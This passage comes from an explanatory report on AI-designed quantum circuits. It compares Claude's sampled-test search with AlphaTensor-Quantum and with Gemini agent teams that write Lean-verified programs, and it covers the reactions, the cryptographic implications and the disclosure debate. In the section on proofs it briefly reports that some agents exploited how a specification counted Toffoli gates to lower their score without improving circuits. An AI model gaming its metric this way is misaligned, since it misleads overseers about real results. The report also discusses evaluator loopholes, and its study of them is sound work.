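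The claim would be much easier to assess with an estimate of the physical qubits and running time needed for one useful problem, using first the old building block and then Claude's on the same assumed hardware. Comparing the two estimates would show whether the new circuit lets that application run on a smaller machine or just makes it run faster on a machine of the same size.

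## How does this compare with other AI systems that design quantum circuits?

Programs that shrink quantum circuits differ most in how they check or guarantee that the smaller circuit still works, and this largely determines which circuits they can find. Rewriting programs make only changes that can't alter a circuit's function. Two systems from Google DeepMind rely on algebra and on formal proof, which give stronger guarantees than Claude's sampled tests but impose other requirements on the search.

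### A saving that rewriting misses

Suppose a circuit has to multiply a₀ + a₁z by b₀ + b₁z, where the coefficients are bits, 1 + 1 = 0 and z² = z + 1. The answer is c₀ + c₁z, with

c₀ = a₀b₀ + a₁b₁

c₁ = a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ + a₁b₁.

These formulas contain four different products of two bits, and each takes one Toffoli gate. (A CNOT gate can copy a₁b₁ from one sum to the other.) A rewriting program can change the order of the four gates and look for identical pairs to delete, but it finds none because each gate has a different pair of controls.

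Three Toffoli gates are enough, because c₁ also equals

a₀b₀ + (a₀ + a₁)(b₀ + b₁).

The circuit already has a₀b₀, and the sums in brackets need only CNOT gates. This is the idea behind Karatsuba's method for multiplying large numbers.

A program that accepts only improvements can't reach the three-gate circuit by safe steps, because it would have to add gates first. For example, a program could compute a₁b₁ separately for each sum and add a₀b₀ to c₁ twice, which doesn't change c₁ because the two copies cancel. The circuit would then have seven Toffoli gates. Four of the products in c₁ then combine into (a₀ + a₁)(b₀ + b₁), which leaves four gates, and sharing a₀b₀ between the two sums leaves three.

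Getting from Euclid's algorithm to Berlekamp–Massey through a chain of safe rewrites would be far harder. The two decoders compute different intermediate values, so the rewrites would have to rebuild most of the circuit before they saved anything.

### AlphaTensor-Quantum

Google DeepMind and the quantum-computing company Quantinuum developed AlphaTensor-Quantum, which found the three-gate multiplication by itself (Ruiz, Laakkonen and colleagues, *Quantum Circuit Optimization with AlphaTensor*, 2024). It ignores the order of the gates and works from a description of what all the T gates do together, so it doesn't need a chain of small improvements.

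In a circuit made of CNOT and T gates, each T gate acts on a sum of some of the input bits. The system combines these sums into a three-dimensional array of 0s and 1s. Cell (i, j, k) is 1 if an odd number of T gates act on sums that include the bits xᵢ, xⱼ and xₖ. Two circuits with the same array do the same thing apart from Clifford gates.

The Toffoli gate is a good example. Built directly, it needs seven T gates, one for each sum that three bits can form:

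x₁, x₂, x₃, x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + x₂ + x₃.

Each bit appears in four of these sums, each pair of bits appears together in two, and all three bits appear together in one. Since four and two are even, the array has a 1 only in the six cells where i, j and k are all different. Any other set of sums that produces the same array gives a valid circuit, and a smaller set gives a circuit with fewer T gates.

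AlphaTensor-Quantum treats the search for a small set as a single-player game. On each move, the player chooses a sum, subtracts its contribution from the array and loses one point. The game ends when every cell is 0. A neural network learns which moves work well by playing many games, much as DeepMind's earlier AlphaZero learned chess and Go. It has to play many because a 60-qubit circuit allows about 10¹⁸ possible moves.

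The game also deducts two points instead of seven for seven moves that form a Toffoli, because extra qubits and measurements can replace the Toffoli's seven T gates. Ruiz and colleagues count the replacement as equivalent to two T gates, assuming a good magic state factory.

The best results were for multiplication in binary fields, the number systems in the small example:

| Bits in each number | Toffoli gates in the original circuit | Toffoli gates after optimization |
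|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 9 |
| 8 | 64 | 29 |
| 10 | 100 | 46 |

The original circuits need m² gates for m-bit numbers, while the optimized ones need roughly m^1.58, the same rate of growth as Karatsuba's method. For two to five bits, the optimized circuits match a known lower limit for ordinary circuits, so they are probably the best possible.

In other tests, the system mostly matched human designs. It halved the number of Toffoli gates in a 2004 addition circuit, matching Gidney's 2018 design without being given his method of uncomputation. It also equalled the best hand-made version of parts of a circuit for FeMoco, scaled down to at most 10 spin-orbitals.

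The main limitation is circuit size. The method replaces Hadamard gates with extra qubits before it builds the array, which can make a circuit much larger. A five-qubit Fourier transform circuit in the benchmark grows to 43 qubits. The team split benchmark circuits that exceeded 60 qubits and optimized the pieces separately, which sometimes gave poor results. For example, without the discount for Toffoli gates, an 8-bit adder had 139 T gates, compared with 129 from an older method. The largest circuit that the system handled in one piece had 72 qubits.

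The score counts only T gates, so the search isn't rewarded for saving qubits, and the Hadamard replacement and the Toffoli discount both add qubits. Training is also slow, and optimizing the addition circuits took about eight hours. The *Reusability Report* (2025), an independent attempt to reproduce the work, had difficulty reproducing some results because the published code didn't include the conversion from circuits to arrays. It also notes that two older optimizers, PyZX and TODD, output a circuit directly, without a long training phase.

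### How Claude's search differs

| | AlphaTensor-Quantum | Claude's search |
|---|---|---|
| What it searches | Sets of T gates that produce a given array | Python programs that generate circuits |
| Training | A neural network trained for this game | A general-purpose language model |
| Basis for correctness | Identical arrays | Tests, usually on sampled inputs |
| Circuit size | Up to 72 qubits in one piece | 935 qubits and 4 million Toffoli gates in one design |
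| Cost minimized | T gates | Toffoli gates multiplied by peak qubits |

The array ensures that AlphaTensor-Quantum's circuits are exactly right on every input, but it also fixes the function they compute. The system therefore can't round a number differently or drop a rare case, both of which Claude can do within the limits of the specification.

The array also limits the size of the circuit, because its number of cells grows with the cube of the number of qubits. For 935 qubits, it would have more than 800 million cells, before adding any qubits to replace Hadamard gates.

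These differences make the headline improvement factors hard to compare. Going from 16 Toffoli gates to 9 is only a 1.8-fold improvement, but 9 is probably the minimum for that multiplication. Claude's 39-fold improvement for the Gaussian is the product of its savings in gates and in qubits, and nobody knows how far the new circuit is from the best possible one. The baselines also differ, since AlphaTensor-Quantum started from the schoolbook method of multiplication, while Gu and colleagues compare Claude's circuits with the best published designs.

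### Programs that come with a proof

In November 2026, Shirobokov and colleagues reported on teams of AI agents that used Google's Gemini 4 to write quantum programs. For each program, the agents also wrote a Lean proof that the program is correct and uses no more than a stated amount of resources.

The researchers begin with a Lean file that defines the task and leaves blanks for the program, its cost and the proofs. In a correctness statement, if one condition holds before the program runs, a second must hold afterwards. For the AND of three bits a, b and c, the first condition is that t and r are 0, and the second is that t is 0 and r is abc.

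The proof works backwards from the second condition. In simplified form, it goes like this:

1. The last gate flips t if a and b are both 1. For t to end at 0, it must be ab before this gate, while r must already be abc.
2. The middle gate flips r if t and c are both 1. Since t is ab, r must be 0 before this gate.
3. The first gate flips t if a and b are both 1, so t must be 0 at the start.

This is the first condition, so the circuit is proven correct for all eight inputs without testing any of them. If a designer leaves out the last gate, the same reasoning requires t to start at ab, which doesn't follow from t = 0, so the proof fails.

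Researchers gave the agents general instructions to reduce the cost but no ideas for particular problems. The teams shared verified programs and notes on failed approaches through a wiki, and criticized each other's unproved ideas at scheduled online conferences. On the three scientific tasks, an average of 61% of the cost reduction came from ideas within a team, 24% from conferences and 15% from the wiki or shared files.

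| Task | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine | more than 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | more than 290-fold |
| Fusion | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8-fold |
| Photochemistry | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2-fold |
| Drug metabolism | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5-fold |

The measure here is the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates. A fifth task, searching a list with several queries at once, is measured by the expected number of rounds of queries. The new programs reduce that number by a factor of up to 1.22 when finding one marked item and up to 2.57 when finding all of them.

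**Fusion.** The program simulates an energetic particle passing through hydrogen fuel, with 218 electrons and 216 protons. It repeats one step many times, and the number of repetitions depends on an upper limit on the strength of the interactions. In the earlier design, this limit had to cover every state of the qubits, including ones that real electrons can't occupy. The new program switches to a description based on the electrons' positions on a grid. At most two electrons can share a grid point, so states with more than two at a point no longer raise the limit. The program needs 12.8 times fewer steps, though each step takes 1.42 times as many T gates. The number of qubits falls from 5,650 to 4,338.

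The photochemistry program simulates 47 nuclei and 187 electrons in a molecule that reacts to light. The earlier design swaps the coordinates of two interacting particles into a fixed set of qubits and later swaps them back. The new design instead loads a temporary copy of the coordinates, which a measurement can clear with few resources. One team proposed this at a conference, and another refined and proved it. This change brought the largest single reduction on this task, 34%.

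**Drug metabolism.** The calculation is for cytochrome P450, an enzyme that helps break down most human medicines. It repeatedly chooses one term from a long list and looks up the term's rotation angles. The earlier design stores the choice as a binary number and reads the angles from a table. In the new design, each term has its own qubit, and only the chosen term's qubit is 1. The circuit can then get each bit of an angle by adding qubits with CNOT gates, without a table. For example, if only terms 2 and 5 have a 1 as the first bit of their angle, the circuit adds qubits 2 and 5 to get that bit.

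Earlier researchers had judged this arrangement slightly worse because it needs extra qubits, and had suggested mixing it with binary numbers. The agents' program uses such a mix. The number of qubits fell from 481 to 333, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4智能体优化量子算法* (2026).

Shirobokov and colleagues say that the three simulations still need far more resources than early error-corrected machines will have.

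### Do any of the tasks overlap?

The three simulations are complete scientific calculations, while Claude's tasks are building blocks. None of Claude's tasks resembles the parallel search, but the arcsine is closely related to Claude's HHL rotation, which requires the angle 2 arcsin(C/λ).

The 290-fold and 32-fold reductions don't measure the same thing. The arcsine program starts from a 25-bit number between −1 and 1, so using it for HHL would also require a circuit to divide C by λ. Its baseline is a 2018 design by Häner, Roetteler and Svore, which has an error of about 10⁻⁶. The arcsine program is about eight times more accurate, so its reduction would be larger against an equally accurate baseline. The 2018 paper also covers Gaussians, which makes it a plausible baseline for one of Claude's other tasks.

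Most of the 290-fold reduction came before the agents used formal proof. They first searched among kickmix circuits, the kind that Claude's evaluator can test, and checked each candidate in seconds. This reduced the product of T gates and qubits about 260-fold, to 415,000. They then dropped the restriction on gates and used Lean to check the results. A better table lookup reduced the product by another 11%, to 369,800 (3,698 T gates on 100 qubits).

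The arcsine result is therefore good evidence for Claude's kind of search. Another company's model, using a fast test and a similar score, also improved greatly on published arithmetic circuits. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes another success by language models on this kind of circuit.

### Proof or sampling?

Claude's evaluator follows one bit string at a time, so it couldn't test the fusion program. That program switches between momentum and position with a quantum Fourier transform, which turns one bit string into a superposition of many.

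Other projects face similar limits. *Quantum Circuit Generation via test-time learning with large language models* scores its circuits by exact simulation and stops at 25 qubits. Lahiri and Marquardt report that the speed and memory of their checking program limit the size of the circuits their search can handle, because the number of fault combinations to check grows quickly.

A proof avoids this limit, but requiring one makes it much harder to shrink a circuit by letting it fail on rare inputs. Claude's inversion circuit stops after 533 steps, although only 590 are certain to be enough for every input. Lean could express the claim that at most 0.02% of inputs fail, and the conditions in DeepMind's library can already take values between 0 and 1. But someone would have to prove how many of roughly 10⁷⁷ inputs need more than 533 steps, which requires new mathematics about divsteps. A sample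 of 100,000 inputs gives a useful estimate of the failure rate straight away. A designer who insisted on a proof would probably have to run all 590 steps, 11% more than Claude's circuit. The decoder would need more storage for the same reason.

A proof can still leave out cases that never occur. The fusion specification covers only states that electrons can be in, which let the agents reduce the number of steps without adding any error. To match the earlier design, the photochemistry specification requires the right result on every state, including impossible ones, so the agents could not reduce the number of steps in the same way.

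A specification can contain mistakes even when the proof is correct. Some agents exploited the way a specification counted Toffoli gates to lower the score without improving the circuit. Lean accepted the proofs because the statements were true, so people and other agents had to notice the problem and correct the rules. Test-based evaluators can have the same kind of loophole.

Proofs take more preparation. Shirobokov and colleagues had to build much of their library from scratch, because existing Lean tools for verifying programs rely on a mathematical property that quantum conditions lack. But verified components are easier to reuse, because another team can build on them without reviewing them or estimating how their failures add up. This matters in a calculation that repeats a component thousands of times.

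Researchers can also make sampled tests stricter, though the tests still aren't proofs. *Reducing the arithmetic cost of quantum derivative pricing with language-model circuit design* (2026) applies the structure of Gu and colleagues' search to a financial problem. Its team fixed the rules for the final test in advance and, for one type of contract, ran the test on a million simulated price paths that the search hadn't used. In *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*, Crichigno and Flammia (2026) validated and froze each evaluator before any agent submitted a solution.

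Both methods could also be used for modular inversion. A Lean proof could cover a complete circuit that runs all 590 steps, and sampling would then only need to estimate how many inputs the 533-step version fails on. An ordinary program can run divsteps directly, without simulating a circuit, so it could test billions of inputs instead of 100,000. Language models might write much of the Lean proof. For *QEDIA* (2026), a system for verifying quantum programs in Lean, GPT and Claude models wrote the proofs under human supervision.

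## How did quantum computing and security commentators respond?

Research groups working on similar problems responded with their own papers within six weeks. They generally welcomed the approach, but some wanted stricter checks on AI-designed circuits. Journalists focused more on cryptography.

### Google's reply

Khattar and colleagues were finishing their paper on the same kind of search when the preprint appeared. In their acknowledgements, dated a week later, they call Claude's circuits "strong results" and say the two projects share several tasks, including the decoder for DQI and two building blocks that press coverage mostly left out. One computes the electrical forces between charged particles, and the other loads tables of data for simulations of electrons in molecules.

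The Google team adds that it worked independently and had described its plans in a recorded talk two weeks earlier. It also says its unpublished circuits improve on everything reported so far for its three benchmarks. Google is withholding these circuits until a public competition with $150,000 in prizes ends.

For now, Google has published a hash of each circuit file. Once the files are public, anyone can recompute the hashes and confirm that Google had these circuits in October. Outsiders can't yet check the claim, because a hash doesn't show how many gates a circuit has. A fair comparison with Claude's circuits would also need matching specifications. For example, Google's benchmark for particle interactions requires 24 bits of relative precision, and a less precise circuit could use fewer gates.

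The acknowledgement doesn't mention rerunning Claude's circuits, so it is an informed opinion and not a replication.

### How strict should the checks be?

A day after Google's paper, Marcos Crichigno and Steve Flammia of the quantum-software company Phasecraft posted *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*. They agree with Gu and colleagues that people can trust circuits designed by AI agents if an ordinary computer can check them. But they want the checks to be exact, because a search can find incorrect circuits that pass sampled tests. They also want evidence, before the search begins, that the evaluator works.

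For example, in Crichigno and Flammia's own project, the first draft of one evaluator checked the signs a circuit produced but not everything the circuit did to its qubits. A circuit that skipped its uncomputation would have passed while using half the resources. They found the mistake by testing the evaluator on deliberately broken circuits.

The code is public, so anyone could try this on Claude's evaluator by taking one of the released circuits, deleting a gate that clears a temporary qubit, and checking whether the evaluator rejects the result. They could then restore the gate and remove a sign correction instead. If either broken circuit passed, every result from that evaluator would be in doubt.

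However, Crichigno and Flammia's method works only for problems whose solutions a computer can verify exactly and efficiently. Nobody can test a point-addition circuit on every pair of points on a 256-bit curve, so such a circuit would qualify only if it came with some kind of proof.

They also report resource requirements separately instead of multiplying them as Claude's evaluator does, because a search can improve a combined score by increasing one requirement to reduce another.

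In November, Shirobokov and colleagues took a position between the two. They consider numerical testing effective when an ordinary computer can simulate the circuit, ideally combined with a formal proof. For general algorithms on hundreds or thousands of qubits, they write that "formal proof is essential".

### A follow-up on RSA

In *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, dated 22 November, researchers at Tsinghua University and a Beijing company credit Gu and colleagues with showing that automated search can improve separate subroutines. They also adopt the file format for circuits from the team's release. This shows that another group found the release useful, but it doesn't test Claude's designs.

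The Tsinghua team aimed to design a complete circuit for breaking 2,048-bit RSA keys. Its method replaces arithmetic on very large numbers with arithmetic modulo about 20,000 small primes. The largest savings in the new circuits come from sharing each table lookup among up to 24 primes, whereas a 2025 design by Gidney needs separate lookups for each prime.

| Design with the lowest combined cost | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
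|---|---|---|
| Gidney, 2025 | 1,691 | 4.71 billion |
| Tsinghua team, 2026 | 2,433 | 0.98 billion |

The combined cost fell by 70%, although the new circuit needs 44% more qubits. (The gate counts use Gidney's convention for adders. A stricter count puts the new circuit just above one billion.)

The team also had to deal with failures too rare for random tests to find. To save qubits, it stores certain sums in registers slightly too small for the largest possible values. The probability of an overflow is around 1 in 10 billion, so 100,000 random tests would have only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one.

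The team instead calculates an upper limit on the probability. For comparison, a hundred thousand throws of ten dice would almost certainly never produce all sixes, but one line of arithmetic gives the chance as 1 in 6¹⁰, or about 1 in 60 million. The team can calculate a limit for the RSA circuit because the sums combine values from tables that the designers know in full.

### Headlines and Bitcoin

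On 19 October, the Russian site SecurityLab published Antipov's article under a headline announcing that Claude Mythos had cut the cost of breaking cryptography 17-fold. Antipov is more careful in the article, explaining that the figure compares one variant of the design with the most compact earlier circuit.

The headline implies that an attack would previously have needed as many resources as that circuit uses, but an attacker who wanted to finish quickly would have started from one of the published circuits with far fewer gates.

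The headline also contrasts Claude's 53 hours with years of work by scientists. Claude could build on the results of much of that work, including the divsteps method. Antipov's article quotes no outside researchers on how hard the remaining problem was.

Other coverage was less dramatic. A day earlier, 林 had asked in a headline how a quantum circuit can save on the "drafts" (temporary values) of a calculation. 林 suggests that the public tasks give researchers and teachers in Taiwan a practical way to examine scientific results produced by AI, and notes that Bo-Yin Yang, who helped invent divsteps, works at Taiwan's Academia Sinica. In the Czech Republic, Křelina included the circuits in a regular news roundup, *Anthropic navrhuje kvantové obvody, rekordní opravy kvantových chyb, korekce v reálném čase*, alongside advances in error correction.

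Some coverage identified the curve in the point-addition task as secp256k1, which Bitcoin uses. The preprint's abstract doesn't name a curve and refers only to inversion modulo a prime. Readers can check this in the released code, because the function that defines the correct answers has to contain the prime, which is 2²⁵⁶ − 2³² − 977 for secp256k1.

Divsteps work for any odd prime, so a similar circuit could attack other curves of the same size, though it would probably need more gates. One such curve is P-256, which many websites use for secure connections.

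### Should circuits for attacks be public?

Google withheld its elliptic-curve circuits in March "to follow responsible disclosure", as Khattar and colleagues put it. In software security, the term usually means reporting a flaw privately and giving the people responsible time to fix it before publishing the details. Google supported its warning with a zero-knowledge proof, which provided evidence without revealing the circuits.

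The usual practice doesn't fit quantum attacks very well. No existing machine can run the circuits, so publishing them puts nobody at immediate risk. But replacing the cryptography takes many years, and a published circuit will still be available when large enough machines exist. Bitcoin also has no single company that could receive a private report and install a fix.

Withholding a circuit protects people only until someone else designs one that is as good. In this case, it took about two months for Schrottenloher to publish circuits with similar resource counts. Participants in the ECDSA.Fail contest then used Google's test program to find better ones. According to Khattar and colleagues, most of the more than 100 participants had no background in quantum computing. If people without specialist training can use AI agents to match a secret design, secrecy is likely to give defenders less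 time than it once did.

Publishing circuits lets outsiders look for errors and try their own inputs. It also lets them reuse the work for other purposes. For example, a group studying financial derivatives reused the structure of Gu and colleagues' search. Long and colleagues make a similar case for their open contest.

Publishing the work lets future attackers reuse it. Claude's finished circuit probably adds little to their options, since contest entries with lower published counts were already public. The technique for recovering past branches could matter more if someone combines it with other ideas to make a better attack. But publishing the technique also makes it easier to check and to use in harmless applications.

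In their abstract, Gu and colleagues present the inversion circuit as an advance in reversible arithmetic, without discussing attacks or making a security argument for releasing the design.

The two camps overlap. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency, co-wrote both the Google paper that withheld its circuits and the paper on the open contest. Several other cryptocurrency organisations, including Eigen Labs and StarkWare, also took part in the contest. They have a direct interest in knowing how soon an attack could work.

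### The move to quantum-resistant cryptography

The US standards agency NIST has already standardised replacements for cryptography that quantum computers could break. Long and colleagues give these target dates for the change:

| Date | What is planned |
|---|---|
| After 2030 | NIST would deprecate today's public-key methods at the 112-bit security level, which means discouraging their use |
| By 2031 | Sensitive US federal systems should have moved to new digital signatures |
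| After 2035 | NIST would disallow the methods it had deprecated |

The NIST dates come from a draft. A method has 112-bit security if the best attack using an ordinary computer takes about 2¹¹² operations. RSA with 2,048-bit keys is at this level. 256-bit elliptic curves have about 128-bit security, and the draft proposes only the 2035 limit for methods this strong.

Claude's circuits alone give little reason to change these dates. Planners have to prepare for the best attack available, and by the published counts a contest entry already needs fewer qubits and gates than they do. The Tsinghua team's RSA result also saves mainly gates. Its smallest circuit has 1,306 logical qubits, compared with 1,323 for the smallest of Gidney's, so it would reduce the time an attack takes much more than the size of the machine required.

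The speed of progress is a better reason to hurry. In 2026 alone, Google, Schrottenloher, the contest and Claude all produced new point-addition circuits, and Claude's search took about 53 hours. Anyone who sets a deadline based on today's best circuit should expect better circuits before that deadline arrives. The 2031 target falls within one forecast's 2027–2033 range for the first attack on a 256-bit curve, and the 2035 limit falls after that range.

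Encrypted messages need protection sooner than signatures because an attacker can record a message now and decrypt it years later. Information that has to stay secret until 2040 may already be at risk, whereas an attacker can't forge a signature until a working quantum computer exists.

For cryptocurrencies, the danger depends on when a public key becomes visible. Some Bitcoin addresses reveal only a hash of the key until the owner spends the coins. An attacker would then have to find the private key before the network confirms the payment, which typically takes about ten minutes. Claude's circuit would take an estimated 28 minutes on a fast machine, which would usually be too long. Coins whose public keys are already visible have no such time limit, so even a slow machine could threaten them. NIST's deadlines don't apply to Bitcoin or Ethereum, whose users and developers would have to agree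 on a change themselves.

AIAIAI.FYI's *Quantum* reports that AI companies have disclosed cryptographic findings to US agencies, and that the National Security Agency wants classified and military networks to speed up their switch to quantum-resistant encryption. *Quantum* doesn't connect the findings with Claude's circuits.

### Who benefits from the result?

Anthropic sells access to Claude, so evidence that the model can do original research is good advertising. Two of the preprint's four authors, Gu and Kemeny, are affiliated with Anthropic. In its summary, the company also presents the work favourably by highlighting improvements of "an order of magnitude or more" in some cases, which readers can easily take as typical.

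QuEra builds quantum computers, and its machines become useful sooner if important algorithms need fewer qubits and gates. Lukin, who co-wrote the preprint, founded the company in 2018, according to the Harvard Office of Technology Development's *Building useful quantum computers in our direct line of sight*.

QuEra and Anthropic were working together before the preprint appeared. In August, QuEra (2026) announced that Claude had developed and tested the control logic for a laser system in one of its computers. QuEra said Claude's controls could restore the system in seconds, while an expert needed minutes. It also said they kept the system steadier than a specialist's manual settings did. QuEra plans to use the approach for other parts of its machines.

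The preprint's first page lists its authors' affiliations with both companies. Researchers who might assess the work often have commercial interests too. Google has a competing AI model and its own quantum computers, but it has also invested in Anthropic and QuEra. Phasecraft used Claude to write its evaluation code and power its competing agents.

These interests can't change a gate count that anyone can reproduce from the released code. They matter more for judgement calls, such as which older circuit to use as a baseline and which result to put first.
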